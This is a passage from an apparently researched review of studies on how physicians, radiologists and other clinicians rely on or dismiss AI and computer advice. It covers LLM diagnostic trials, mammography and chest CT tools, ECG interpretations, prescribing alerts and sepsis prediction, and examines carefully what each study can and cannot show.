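The trial doesn't show how much of this loss the wrong advice caused. Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm from wrong advice. The course did not prevent that harm, even though nobody had to look at the chatbot's answer.

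### Average scores and caught errors

Most trials of language models include no planted errors and measure only whether physicians do better with the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six difficult vignettes in an hour. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and conventional resources, 74% for those with conventional resources alone, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions (a form of under-reliance), but they did not test any of these explanations.

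A later trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases and asked how they would manage the patients. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported the most favourable of these results in 2026, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They reused the vignettes and scoring of the 2024 trial but instructed GPT-4 to work with the physician. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, while another group of 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise their answers afterwards.

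Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for conventional resources. Everett and colleagues explained in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that the 75% is the AI-second group's score before they saw the AI, not the score of a separate group. The seven-point gain in that group therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again.

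Such a gain doesn't show that physicians caught the AI's errors, because physicians can raise their average just by accepting good advice more often. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two invented groups of physicians use it:

| | Right when the AI is right (90 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Group A with AI | 80 | 5 | 85 |
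| Group B with AI | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Both groups improve by ten cases. Group A still finds the right answer in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, whereas group B repeats all of the AI's errors. Readers can't distinguish the two groups if a trial reports only the total. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician who copied all its answers would have scored about as well as either group in that trial.

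The changes within cases are more informative. After the second group had seen the AI's assessment, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the falls and 23 of the rises were by a single point, and some of these falls and many of these rises may reflect only the graders' judgement. The score did not change in another 83 cases. These probably include any case that the physician got wrong at first and the AI also got wrong, so a count of falling scores misses the errors they share.

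Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's assessment depended on the physician's. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI had received the physician's three initial diagnoses, its list contained all of them in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same vignette in only 3%.

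An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less likely to supply one the physician forgot, so both are more likely to miss it. Asking physicians to commit to an answer first may protect their judgement from the AI's influence, but the benefit is smaller if the AI then receives that answer. In principle, a simple remedy could be to have the AI produce its own assessment before it receives the physician's.

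### When recoveries contradict the AI

A vignette normally ends once the participant answers, so participants never learn whether the advice was right. At work, doctors see some patients recover or get worse, and they might learn from this which advice to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

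The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The AI's labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In one experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

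| | Label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated fewer of the patients labeled "low-sensitivity" and still believed at the end that the drug worked less well for them. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients than of the others, which meant about five fewer recoveries when the drug was effective. These patients resemble those whom an AI does not flag, in that the doctor did less for them because the software gave no reason to do more.

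The physicians' decisions also made the label look correct. With the effective drug, about 19 of the 30 "high-sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who counted recoveries without considering who had been treated would think the AI was right. This can't explain the result with the useless drug, because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did.

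Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. That is fair for the useless drug, but it is less clear how much they could have learned about the labels. With the effective drug, the average physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if the same share of each group recovered, numbers this small would be compatible with a true difference in recovery rates of up to 28 percentage points. A physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have kept some of that trust, and the two ratings differed by only 18.5 points.

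The rating scale may also have confused the physicians. Vinas and colleagues calculated the correct rating by subtracting the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it. But in both experiments the physicians rated the drug at just under 70 for "high-sensitivity" patients, close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Some may have reported that figure. This would not explain the lower ratings for the other group. The label is the obvious explanation for those, though there was no group without labels for comparison.

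Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how they treated the patients. Vinas and colleagues measured both only with the effective drug. They acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to suspect that the system was unvalidated. This reasoning justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

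### Stated trust in agentic models

Some newer language models, which developers call agentic, can search the literature, analyse images or use a clinical calculator while they work on a case. Users can see some of these steps, which may make the advice easier to check but may also make it look better supported than it is.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians assess answers to 315 cases with images, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. For each case, the physicians ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They also compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

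The agentic model was right in only about 110 of the 315 cases, as judged by another language model. The physicians ranked its answer first in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of them. Yan and colleagues count these 49 cases, 23.9% of the model's wrong answers, as over-reliance. The figure was 27.4% for the version without tools.

These figures measure preferences among three answers, not treatment decisions. The physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so when all three models were wrong, a wrong answer came first even if no physician would have acted on it. More encouragingly, they put 105 of the agentic model's 110 correct answers first. Because the study had only three physicians and Yan and colleagues queried the models in June 2025, neither result is much evidence of how doctors would use current systems.

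### When the correct diagnosis is missing from the list

When an AI works with written cases, it can leave the right diagnosis off a list of possibilities or omit the decisive finding from a summary of the patient's record. These omissions are similar to failing to mark a cancer on an image. Few experiments seem to isolate the effect of either one. Experiments that plant a wrong diagnosis in the AI's output don't, because the wrong diagnosis misleads the physician as well as replacing the correct one.

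The closest experiment is a Japanese trial from before chatbots. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, used software that questions patients before they see a doctor, writes up their history and lists ten possible diagnoses. Eleven physicians read 16 of these histories with the list, and eleven read them without it. They had two minutes per case and could name up to three diagnoses. They could not return to an earlier case, according to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, the main report of the trial.

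The list did not contain the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. In these cases, 56% of the diagnoses given by physicians who saw the list were on it. Physicians would have suspected many of these anyway. Among physicians who never saw the list, the share was about 15 percentage points lower. Physicians named almost three diagnoses per case, so the list replaced about one diagnosis in every two or three cases.

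The replaced diagnosis may not have been the correct one. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another is no worse off, so the 15 points measure the list's influence rather than the number of additional misses. They do show how a list that omits the correct diagnosis could do harm when a physician can give only three. A listed diagnosis could displace the correct one by coming to mind first, even if it isn't convincing enough to refute it.

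Physicians took about 30 percentage points fewer of their diagnoses from the list when it was wrong than when it contained the right answer, so they had some sense of when it was wrong. Most residents and attending physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns had looked at it right after reading the case. The list's influence on attending physicians was smaller and not statistically significant, but there were only nine of them.

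Harada and colleagues use the term "omission error" for rejecting a correct suggestion, which is under-reliance and nearly the opposite of what Skitka meant by it. Rates of omission errors from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

The trial can't show what happens when the software leaves out a finding. Physicians in both groups read histories written by the software, so if it had failed to record a symptom, neither group would have known about it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give every physician the full record, also give half of them a summary that omits the key finding, and compare how many in each group acted on that finding. The record would also have to be too long to read comfortably in the time allowed, because physicians who can easily read everything have little need for a summary.

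## How a recommendation becomes a decision at work

In an experiment, the researcher records the clinician's answer. At work, the AI result is one of many things on the screen. The clinician compares it with their first impression, sometimes looks again, then keeps or changes their judgement and signs a report. Over-reliance can begin at any of these steps.

The most detailed account is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). Starting in January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, and took notes on over 1,000 cases. One department used AI to find nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans of the lungs. Another used it to mark mammograms. The third used it to estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which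 helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth.

### When the result appears

In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own judgement before they looked at the AI's result. Chest and breast radiologists then clicked a button to display the AI's circles or other shapes on the image. The bone-age software had already entered its estimate in the draft report, which was open on a second monitor, so radiologists had to keep themselves from looking at it until they had made their own. None of the tools explained its result.

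Lebovitz and colleagues point out that radiologists normally consult a colleague only when they are in serious doubt. With the software, they had to deal with a second opinion on every case, even simple ones.

An AI result doesn't always arrive before the radiologist has to decide. For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network and used software that marks suspected bleeding in the brain. Seven commented that the result was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their report. A late result can't help the radiologist decide, but it might still be held against them if it turns out to be right, and one respondent feared that it "could potentially 'frame' me".

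### When the AI agrees

The AI's result differed from the radiologist's first judgement in most of the cases Lebovitz and colleagues observed. When the two agreed, the radiologists moved on quickly to the final report. One chest radiologist felt "very comfortable saying there's no lung nodules" when the software had found none either. Another said such a result "puts a big smile on my face".

Some relief is reasonable after a negative result, but the radiologist can't tell a correct negative from one where both they and the software missed a nodule. In this hospital, disagreement between the two made people look again, and there is no disagreement when both miss the same nodule.

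*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reassurance an AI result gives. Ten Romanian radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging rated 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images with their earlier answers and the AI's result, which ranged from "no findings" to "high suspicion". They could change the rating, the confidence or both, and had to give a reason for any change.

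The residents changed their rating in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and their confidence in 429 (19.2%). Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. Yet their ratings hardly became more accurate. They exactly matched those of two experts in 46.6% of readings before and 47.6% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI result. They attributed 271 of these changes (83.4%) to trusting the AI over their initial judgement, and only 18 to a finding they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues suspect "passive reassurance", in which the AI result makes residents more confident without their looking at the image again. In 200 of the 325 readings, the AI had found nothing in the breast.

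The residents' reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the residents had only three to choose from: the AI had pointed out something overlooked, they trusted the AI over their own judgement, or "other/unclear". A resident who had examined the image again and reached the same conclusion had no suitable answer. "Trust in AI over initial judgment" also fits poorly when the resident kept the initial judgement. No group looked at the images a second time without AI, so some of the added confidence may come from seeing a case again.

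### Who has time to look again

The three departments in the American hospital behaved very differently when the AI disagreed with them. Chest radiologists examined each spot the software had marked by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One was puzzled by three marks on spots he had not considered nodules. After checking, he added two to his report and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices", and the chest radiologists regularly changed their judgement as a result. When technical problems kept the AI result from loading, one radiologist set the case aside and phoned a technician for it.

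Breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. After years of seeing unexplained marks on harmless tissue, they expected little from the software.

Pediatric radiologists looked again when the software's bone age differed from theirs, but they had only the same X-ray and book of reference images to consult. The software gave ages in years and months, such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists matched the X-ray to standards one year apart. They had no way to check the software's extra precision and rarely changed their minds.

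Time alone doesn't explain the difference, since the chest radiologists were busy too. They could also examine their scans in many ways, and they thought the software found nodules they would miss. Lebovitz and colleagues list all three as possible reasons. The study covered only one department of each kind, so it can't show which mattered most.

Saving effort may explain both the breast radiologists' behaviour and the seemingly conflicting finding that pathologists gave an AI estimate more weight during a countdown. A pathologist with ten seconds to estimate a percentage can save work by moving towards the AI's number, and a radiologist who has already finished reading a mammogram can save work by ignoring the AI's marks. If this is right, clinicians in a hurry will dismiss many marks and also accept unmarked images, because both are quick.

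The breast radiologists denied the second half of this. One said they could not drop a plan for a biopsy just because the software considered the area normal. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign after seeing the new images. But in these cases the radiologist had already noticed something, so they don't show how long anyone kept searching an image that looked clear to both the radiologist and the AI.

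Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought. In nearly all the cases they describe, the radiologists ignored it, so the study is better evidence of under-reliance than of over-reliance. The researchers had no long-term data on the patients, so they could not tell which judgements were right. The hospital was also well funded and had leading experts. Doctors who know that a researcher is watching may also take more care than usual.

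### What disagreement costs

The more recent survey of remote radiologists also found that checking the AI takes time. Only seven of the 65 respondents agreed that it had helped them read scans faster, while 22 agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Twenty agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and a few wrote that the alarms had led them to consult colleagues more.

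Radiologists and pathologists interviewed for *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (2024) hoped that AI would reduce their workload, but many doubted that it would. Checking its output is a new task, and how much they check depends partly on how much they trust the algorithm. Lebovitz and colleagues worry that managers who buy AI to save time will press doctors to spend less time on each case, which would discourage the checks that made the software useful to the chest radiologists.

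AI may affect reading time differently from one radiologist to another. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, one of two radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, and the other took longer with it. Two radiologists are too few to establish a pattern, but averaging their reading times would have hidden the difference.

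Few of the remote radiologists saw themselves as deferring to the AI. About half (33 of 65) trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Four (6.2%) agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result.

The last figure is weak evidence of how radiologists behave, because they may not notice if they stop searching a few seconds earlier, or may not want to admit it, even anonymously. The question about conflict doesn't help with joint misses either, because the radiologist and the software don't disagree when both miss a bleed.

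### Which judgements change

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tracked the judgements of 40 diagnostic radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 students as they received AI feedback in stages. Each participant received three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand and judged whether each image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, and finally the AI's verdict with its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

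After all the feedback, accuracy was 13.4 percentage points higher than at the start when the AI was correct and 4.8 points lower when it was incorrect. When the AI was incorrect, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students said the verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. In another 27.0% of responses, students said they had reconsidered but kept their answer, compared with 12.9% for radiographers, and a count of changed answers would miss this hesitation.

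People seemed good at telling helpful advice from harmful advice. Where the AI was right, their accuracy before seeing its advice was 49.2%, and the advice reduced their errors by about a quarter. Where it was wrong, their initial accuracy was 62.3%, and the advice reduced their correct judgements by only about one in 13.

But the starting and final figures aren't directly comparable, because participants first judged each image separately and then judged the whole examination at the end. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so seeing all the images together could raise accuracy without any help from the AI. If that added five points, the advice itself would account for a gain of about eight points when correct and a loss of about ten when wrong. Rainey and colleagues asked for a judgement on the whole examination just before they showed the AI's verdict, which would have been a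 better baseline, but they left those answers out of the analysis. Forty of the 94 participants did the study on a mobile phone, and only three used a diagnostic workstation.

The pattern in when the Romanian residents changed their ratings is consistent with the idea that people defer to the AI mainly when they are unsure. They changed 27.0% of the ratings they had initially given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5. Their reasons for changing a rating were more evenly spread than their reasons for changing only their confidence. They attributed 79 of the 216 rating changes to something the AI had pointed out and 70 to trust in the AI, and gave no clear reason for the other 67.

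Residents mostly changed their ratings in the direction of the AI's result. They raised 63 ratings and lowered three when the result was "high suspicion", and lowered 67 and raised 12 when it was "no findings". The AI had analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, whereas the residents also had tomosynthesis, a series of images that shows the breast in thin layers. Residents who lowered a rating because the AI had found nothing were therefore sometimes deferring to a system that had analysed fewer images than they had.

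Of the 216 changed ratings, 131 moved closer to the experts' ratings and 80 moved further away. Cîrlig and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the 67 ratings lowered after "no findings", which are the most relevant to missed disease. The experts' ratings also don't establish which women had cancer.

### When radiologists distrust the machine more than a colleague

Experienced radiologists can judge software more harshly than they judge people. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four French radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn around suspicious areas by a first reader, which was an AI in about half of the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. The boxes looked the same either way, and the second readers learned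 their source in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI as when it came from another radiologist, after adjusting for whether that opinion was correct. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers overturning the AI's false alarms more readily than those of other radiologists.

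Some of the AI's false alarms may have been easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its marks on coarse, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. But obvious errors can't explain the effect of the label. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader was the AI and in 13.6% when they did not. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, a label made no significant difference to the diagnoses. The French radiologists had more reason to be suspicious because they had read a summary of the software's performance and typical failures beforehand.

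These results are evidence against the idea that clinicians generally defer to machines, but are much less reassuring about missed disease. Each reading in the table is of one breast, and the figures combine AI and human first readers.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader agreed | Second reader disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 |
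| Marked a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly marked nothing | 998 | 943 | 55 |

Second readers overturned about half of the false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 missed cancers (38%). Some of the other 32 were probably hard for anyone to see. No second reader judged the same cases without a first opinion, so it is unclear how many of these misses, if any, the missing boxes caused.

Distrust also led second readers to dismiss correct marks. All 13 that they dismissed came from the AI, and they dismissed none of the cancers that a colleague had marked. They were better at rejecting the AI's errors than those of colleagues, but the AI had raised more false alarms than they could correct, so the final decisions were less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%).

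### Signing the report

Whoever signs the report is responsible for it. A chest radiologist in the American hospital doubted that AI would make anyone look less closely, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Responsibility can also make it harder to disagree with the software. In the survey of remote radiologists, 21 of 65 (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode an AI recommendation.

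In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI had recommended standard care and whether the physician had accepted its advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice, although legal scholars had expected doctors to risk more by following unusual AI advice. The paper adds that this need not apply in countries where court-appointed experts decide.

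A 2026 experiment examined the same question in radiology. According to Penn State, the researchers came from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall. They included Bernstein, who had also led the experiment with falsely labelled chest X-rays. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 282 participants read about an invented malpractice case involving a 50-year-old patient. The AI had correctly flagged bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist had not reported it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result in view. In the other, the same radiologist read it first without the AI result and then again with it.

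About 75% of participants found the radiologist in breach of the duty of care after the radiologist did one reading, and 53% after two. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that explanation fits poorly because the radiologist had just contradicted it.

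Even with two readings, more than half of the participants blamed the radiologist. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on a flag they think is wrong. Following a false flag leads to another scan or a consultation, which is unlikely to end in court, while dismissing a correct one leaves a record that they rejected the software's warning. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore mainly encourage commission errors. It gives radiologists no similar reason to search an unflagged scan more carefully, although they can still be sued for missing disease there.

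This inference about clinicians comes from mock jurors' answers about an invented case, not from radiologists' decisions. In Bernstein's earlier chest X-ray experiment, which tested radiologists, keeping the AI result on file had only a small effect on their decisions.

The invented case also left out the situation in which both the software and the radiologist miss the bleeding. Nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce the radiologist's liability in that situation (AJMC, 2026). The radiologist could say that the software found nothing either, and jurors might accept that as an excuse or see it as proof that the radiologist relied too much on the software.

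## Alerts and triage: the patients a system does not flag

Alerts and triage software act before a doctor reviews a scan or test result. They can influence which patient a doctor sees first, how closely nurses watch someone overnight, or whether a doctor looks at a test result at all. In breast screening, AI can also determine whether one or two people read a mammogram. When such software fails to flag a sick patient, the result may be a delay instead of a wrong diagnosis.

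Suppose a patient on a ward develops a serious infection and the software issues no alert. Six hours later a nurse notices the patient is confused, and a doctor starts treatment. This case would count as a success if only final diagnoses were measured. The harm comes from the six-hour delay, so a study of triage has to measure time as well as accuracy.

### When a prescribing alert fails to appear

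Electronic prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues tested what happens when a warning fails to appear. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine the patient should not receive. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

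For three patients, the students had no alerts. For another three, an alert appeared when they entered the dangerous medicine. For the last three, the system warned about a safe medicine but not about the dangerous one. The students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and they could open a drug reference from the same screen to check.

| | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
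|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the errors without alerts, so they would have missed most of the 77.8% anyway. The faulty alerts account for the other 29 percentage points. Correct alerts had a larger effect, cutting missed errors by 41 points. At these rates, alerts would have to fail for about 59% of dangerous prescriptions before students missed more errors than they would without alerts. The break-even point could be lower for a more reliable system, because people check less when a system rarely fails, and these students saw it fail for half of the patients who had alerts.

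The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a missing alert, because every missing alert came with a false one. A student who had just handled a warning about one medicine may have assumed that this was the patient's only problem. In the 2004 CAD experiment, readers missed more cancers when the software marked nothing than when it marked the wrong places, so the false alerts may not have made the students' omissions worse. A group that received no alert at all for the dangerous medicine, but believed the system was checking, would have settled this.

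Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no significant difference to the errors that faulty alerts caused. This is weak evidence that the same holds for busy doctors, because the students were interrupted only once per patient and their half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen to remind them where they were. Working prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* also raised the possibility of over-reliance, but interviews can't show how often it leads to errors.

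### Wrong readings on ECG printouts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most modern ECG machines print a suggested interpretation with the trace. Doctors have used these interpretations for decades, so researchers can study what happened in ordinary practice when one was wrong.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked computer readings of electrocardiograms from 31 health centres in southern Sweden. Atrial fibrillation and flutter are heart rhythm disorders that raise the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat them with drugs that reduce clotting. Over six months, the software reported one of these disorders in 988 patients. Specialists re-examined the traces and found 89 of the reports wrong. The doctor's own reading was on record for 77 of these, and in 36 of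 the 77 (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticlotting drugs they didn't need. None had a major bleed, and five later received the correct diagnosis.

Hospital doctors did better in a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, as summarised by Lindow and colleagues. They failed to correct 24% of 382 wrong reports of these disorders. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) write in *Black Box Warning* that 10% of the wrong reports led to unnecessary treatment. Lindow and colleagues say that treatment changed in 42%, which is consistent with the 10% if they counted only the reports that doctors failed to correct.

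Some of these doctors might have made the same mistake without a printout. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the traces were hard to read, and they describe a randomised trial by Tsai and others that included unaided readings. When the printout was wrong, residents read 48% of ECGs correctly with it and 57% without it, so 43% of the unaided readings were also wrong. When the printout was right, they read 68% correctly with it and 53% without it. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), 30 doctors training in cardiology and other specialties read 100 ECGs. A single wrong suggestion again reduced their accuracy substantially, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

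A printout can also change treatment without changing how the doctor reads the trace. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents heard a short case and received the same ECG, some with a printout that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The two groups interpreted the trace about equally well, but 30% of those with the wrong printout recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those without a printout. The gap was similar among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% compared with 25%. Perhaps the printout made them more willing to act on their own reading. The experiment used only one ECG, but it suggests that studies recording only interpretations underestimate software's influence.

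These results all concern wrong statements that a doctor could see and dispute. Lindow and colleagues found their cases by searching a database for the words "atrial fibrillation" and "atrial flutter". If the software had overlooked one of these rhythm disorders, its report didn't contain the words and the search missed the case. The database held ECGs from about 12,000 other patients, and the study can't show how many of them had a disorder that both the software and the doctor missed.

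### Does a doctor need to look at a "normal" ECG?

Some researchers have proposed that emergency department staff don't need to check an ECG immediately if the computer labels it normal. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of every adult with chest pain within ten minutes, as Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*. The aim is to find ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that shows a typical ECG pattern and requires doctors to reopen an artery at once. Few of these patients have a STEMI, so emergency physicians repeatedly break off other work to read ECGs that show no emergency, and an interruption can harm the patient they were treating.

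In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) disagree with four studies that they say concluded the physician need not review a triage ECG if the software labels it "normal". They collected 42 patients who had a heart attack from a blocked coronary artery and at least one ECG that conventional software had labelled normal or otherwise normal. In 37 of the 42, the first ECG had such a label. Four of the ECGs labelled normal met the formal criteria for STEMI. A newer AI program identified a blocked artery on 34 of the 42 first ECGs.

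These cases show that a "normal" printout can accompany a dangerous heart attack, but not how often it does. Most came from a blog by one of the researchers, Stephen Smith, and the study included a patient only if Smith had recognised the heart attack on the ECG. Every patient had a blocked artery, so the study can't show how many false alarms the newer AI would raise. One of the researchers works for the company that makes that AI.

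The two sides also look for different things. Deutsch and colleagues asked whether a normal printout rules out STEMI. Karim and colleagues look for blocked arteries, fewer than half of which, they write, produce the STEMI pattern. A normal printout could therefore rule out STEMI perfectly and still miss many patients who need urgent treatment. Karim and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of first ECGs for chest pain in the United States come from patients with a blocked artery but no STEMI pattern. The share among normal printouts should be lower, because most ECGs of heart attacks without obvious signs are labeled "nonspecific" rather than "normal". Whether it is low enough depends on how much harm the interruptions do, which a series of missed heart attacks can't measure.

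In eight patients in the series, both programs eventually identified a heart attack, but the conventional software did so an average of 69 minutes after the newer AI, usually on a later ECG. A doctor who waited for the printout to change would have lost that time. Karim and colleagues did not measure how long the treating doctors waited, or whether the word "normal" reassured them.

If a hospital let ECGs that the software labelled normal wait, it would be deciding in advance to rely on the software for all those patients, before any doctor had formed a judgement. Training doctors to be more sceptical would not help, because they wouldn't have the ECG in front of them.

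Some misses are more falsely reassuring than others. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which software detected 58 of 100 STEMIs. The most common printouts for the 42 it missed were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Both give the reader a reason to check the trace, so these misses were probably less reassuring than 42 "normal" printouts would have been.

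### Sepsis alerts and the patients below the threshold

Sepsis can kill quickly, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, that calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital chooses.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evaluation of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model failed to flag 1,709 of those (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Epic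 had reported much better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

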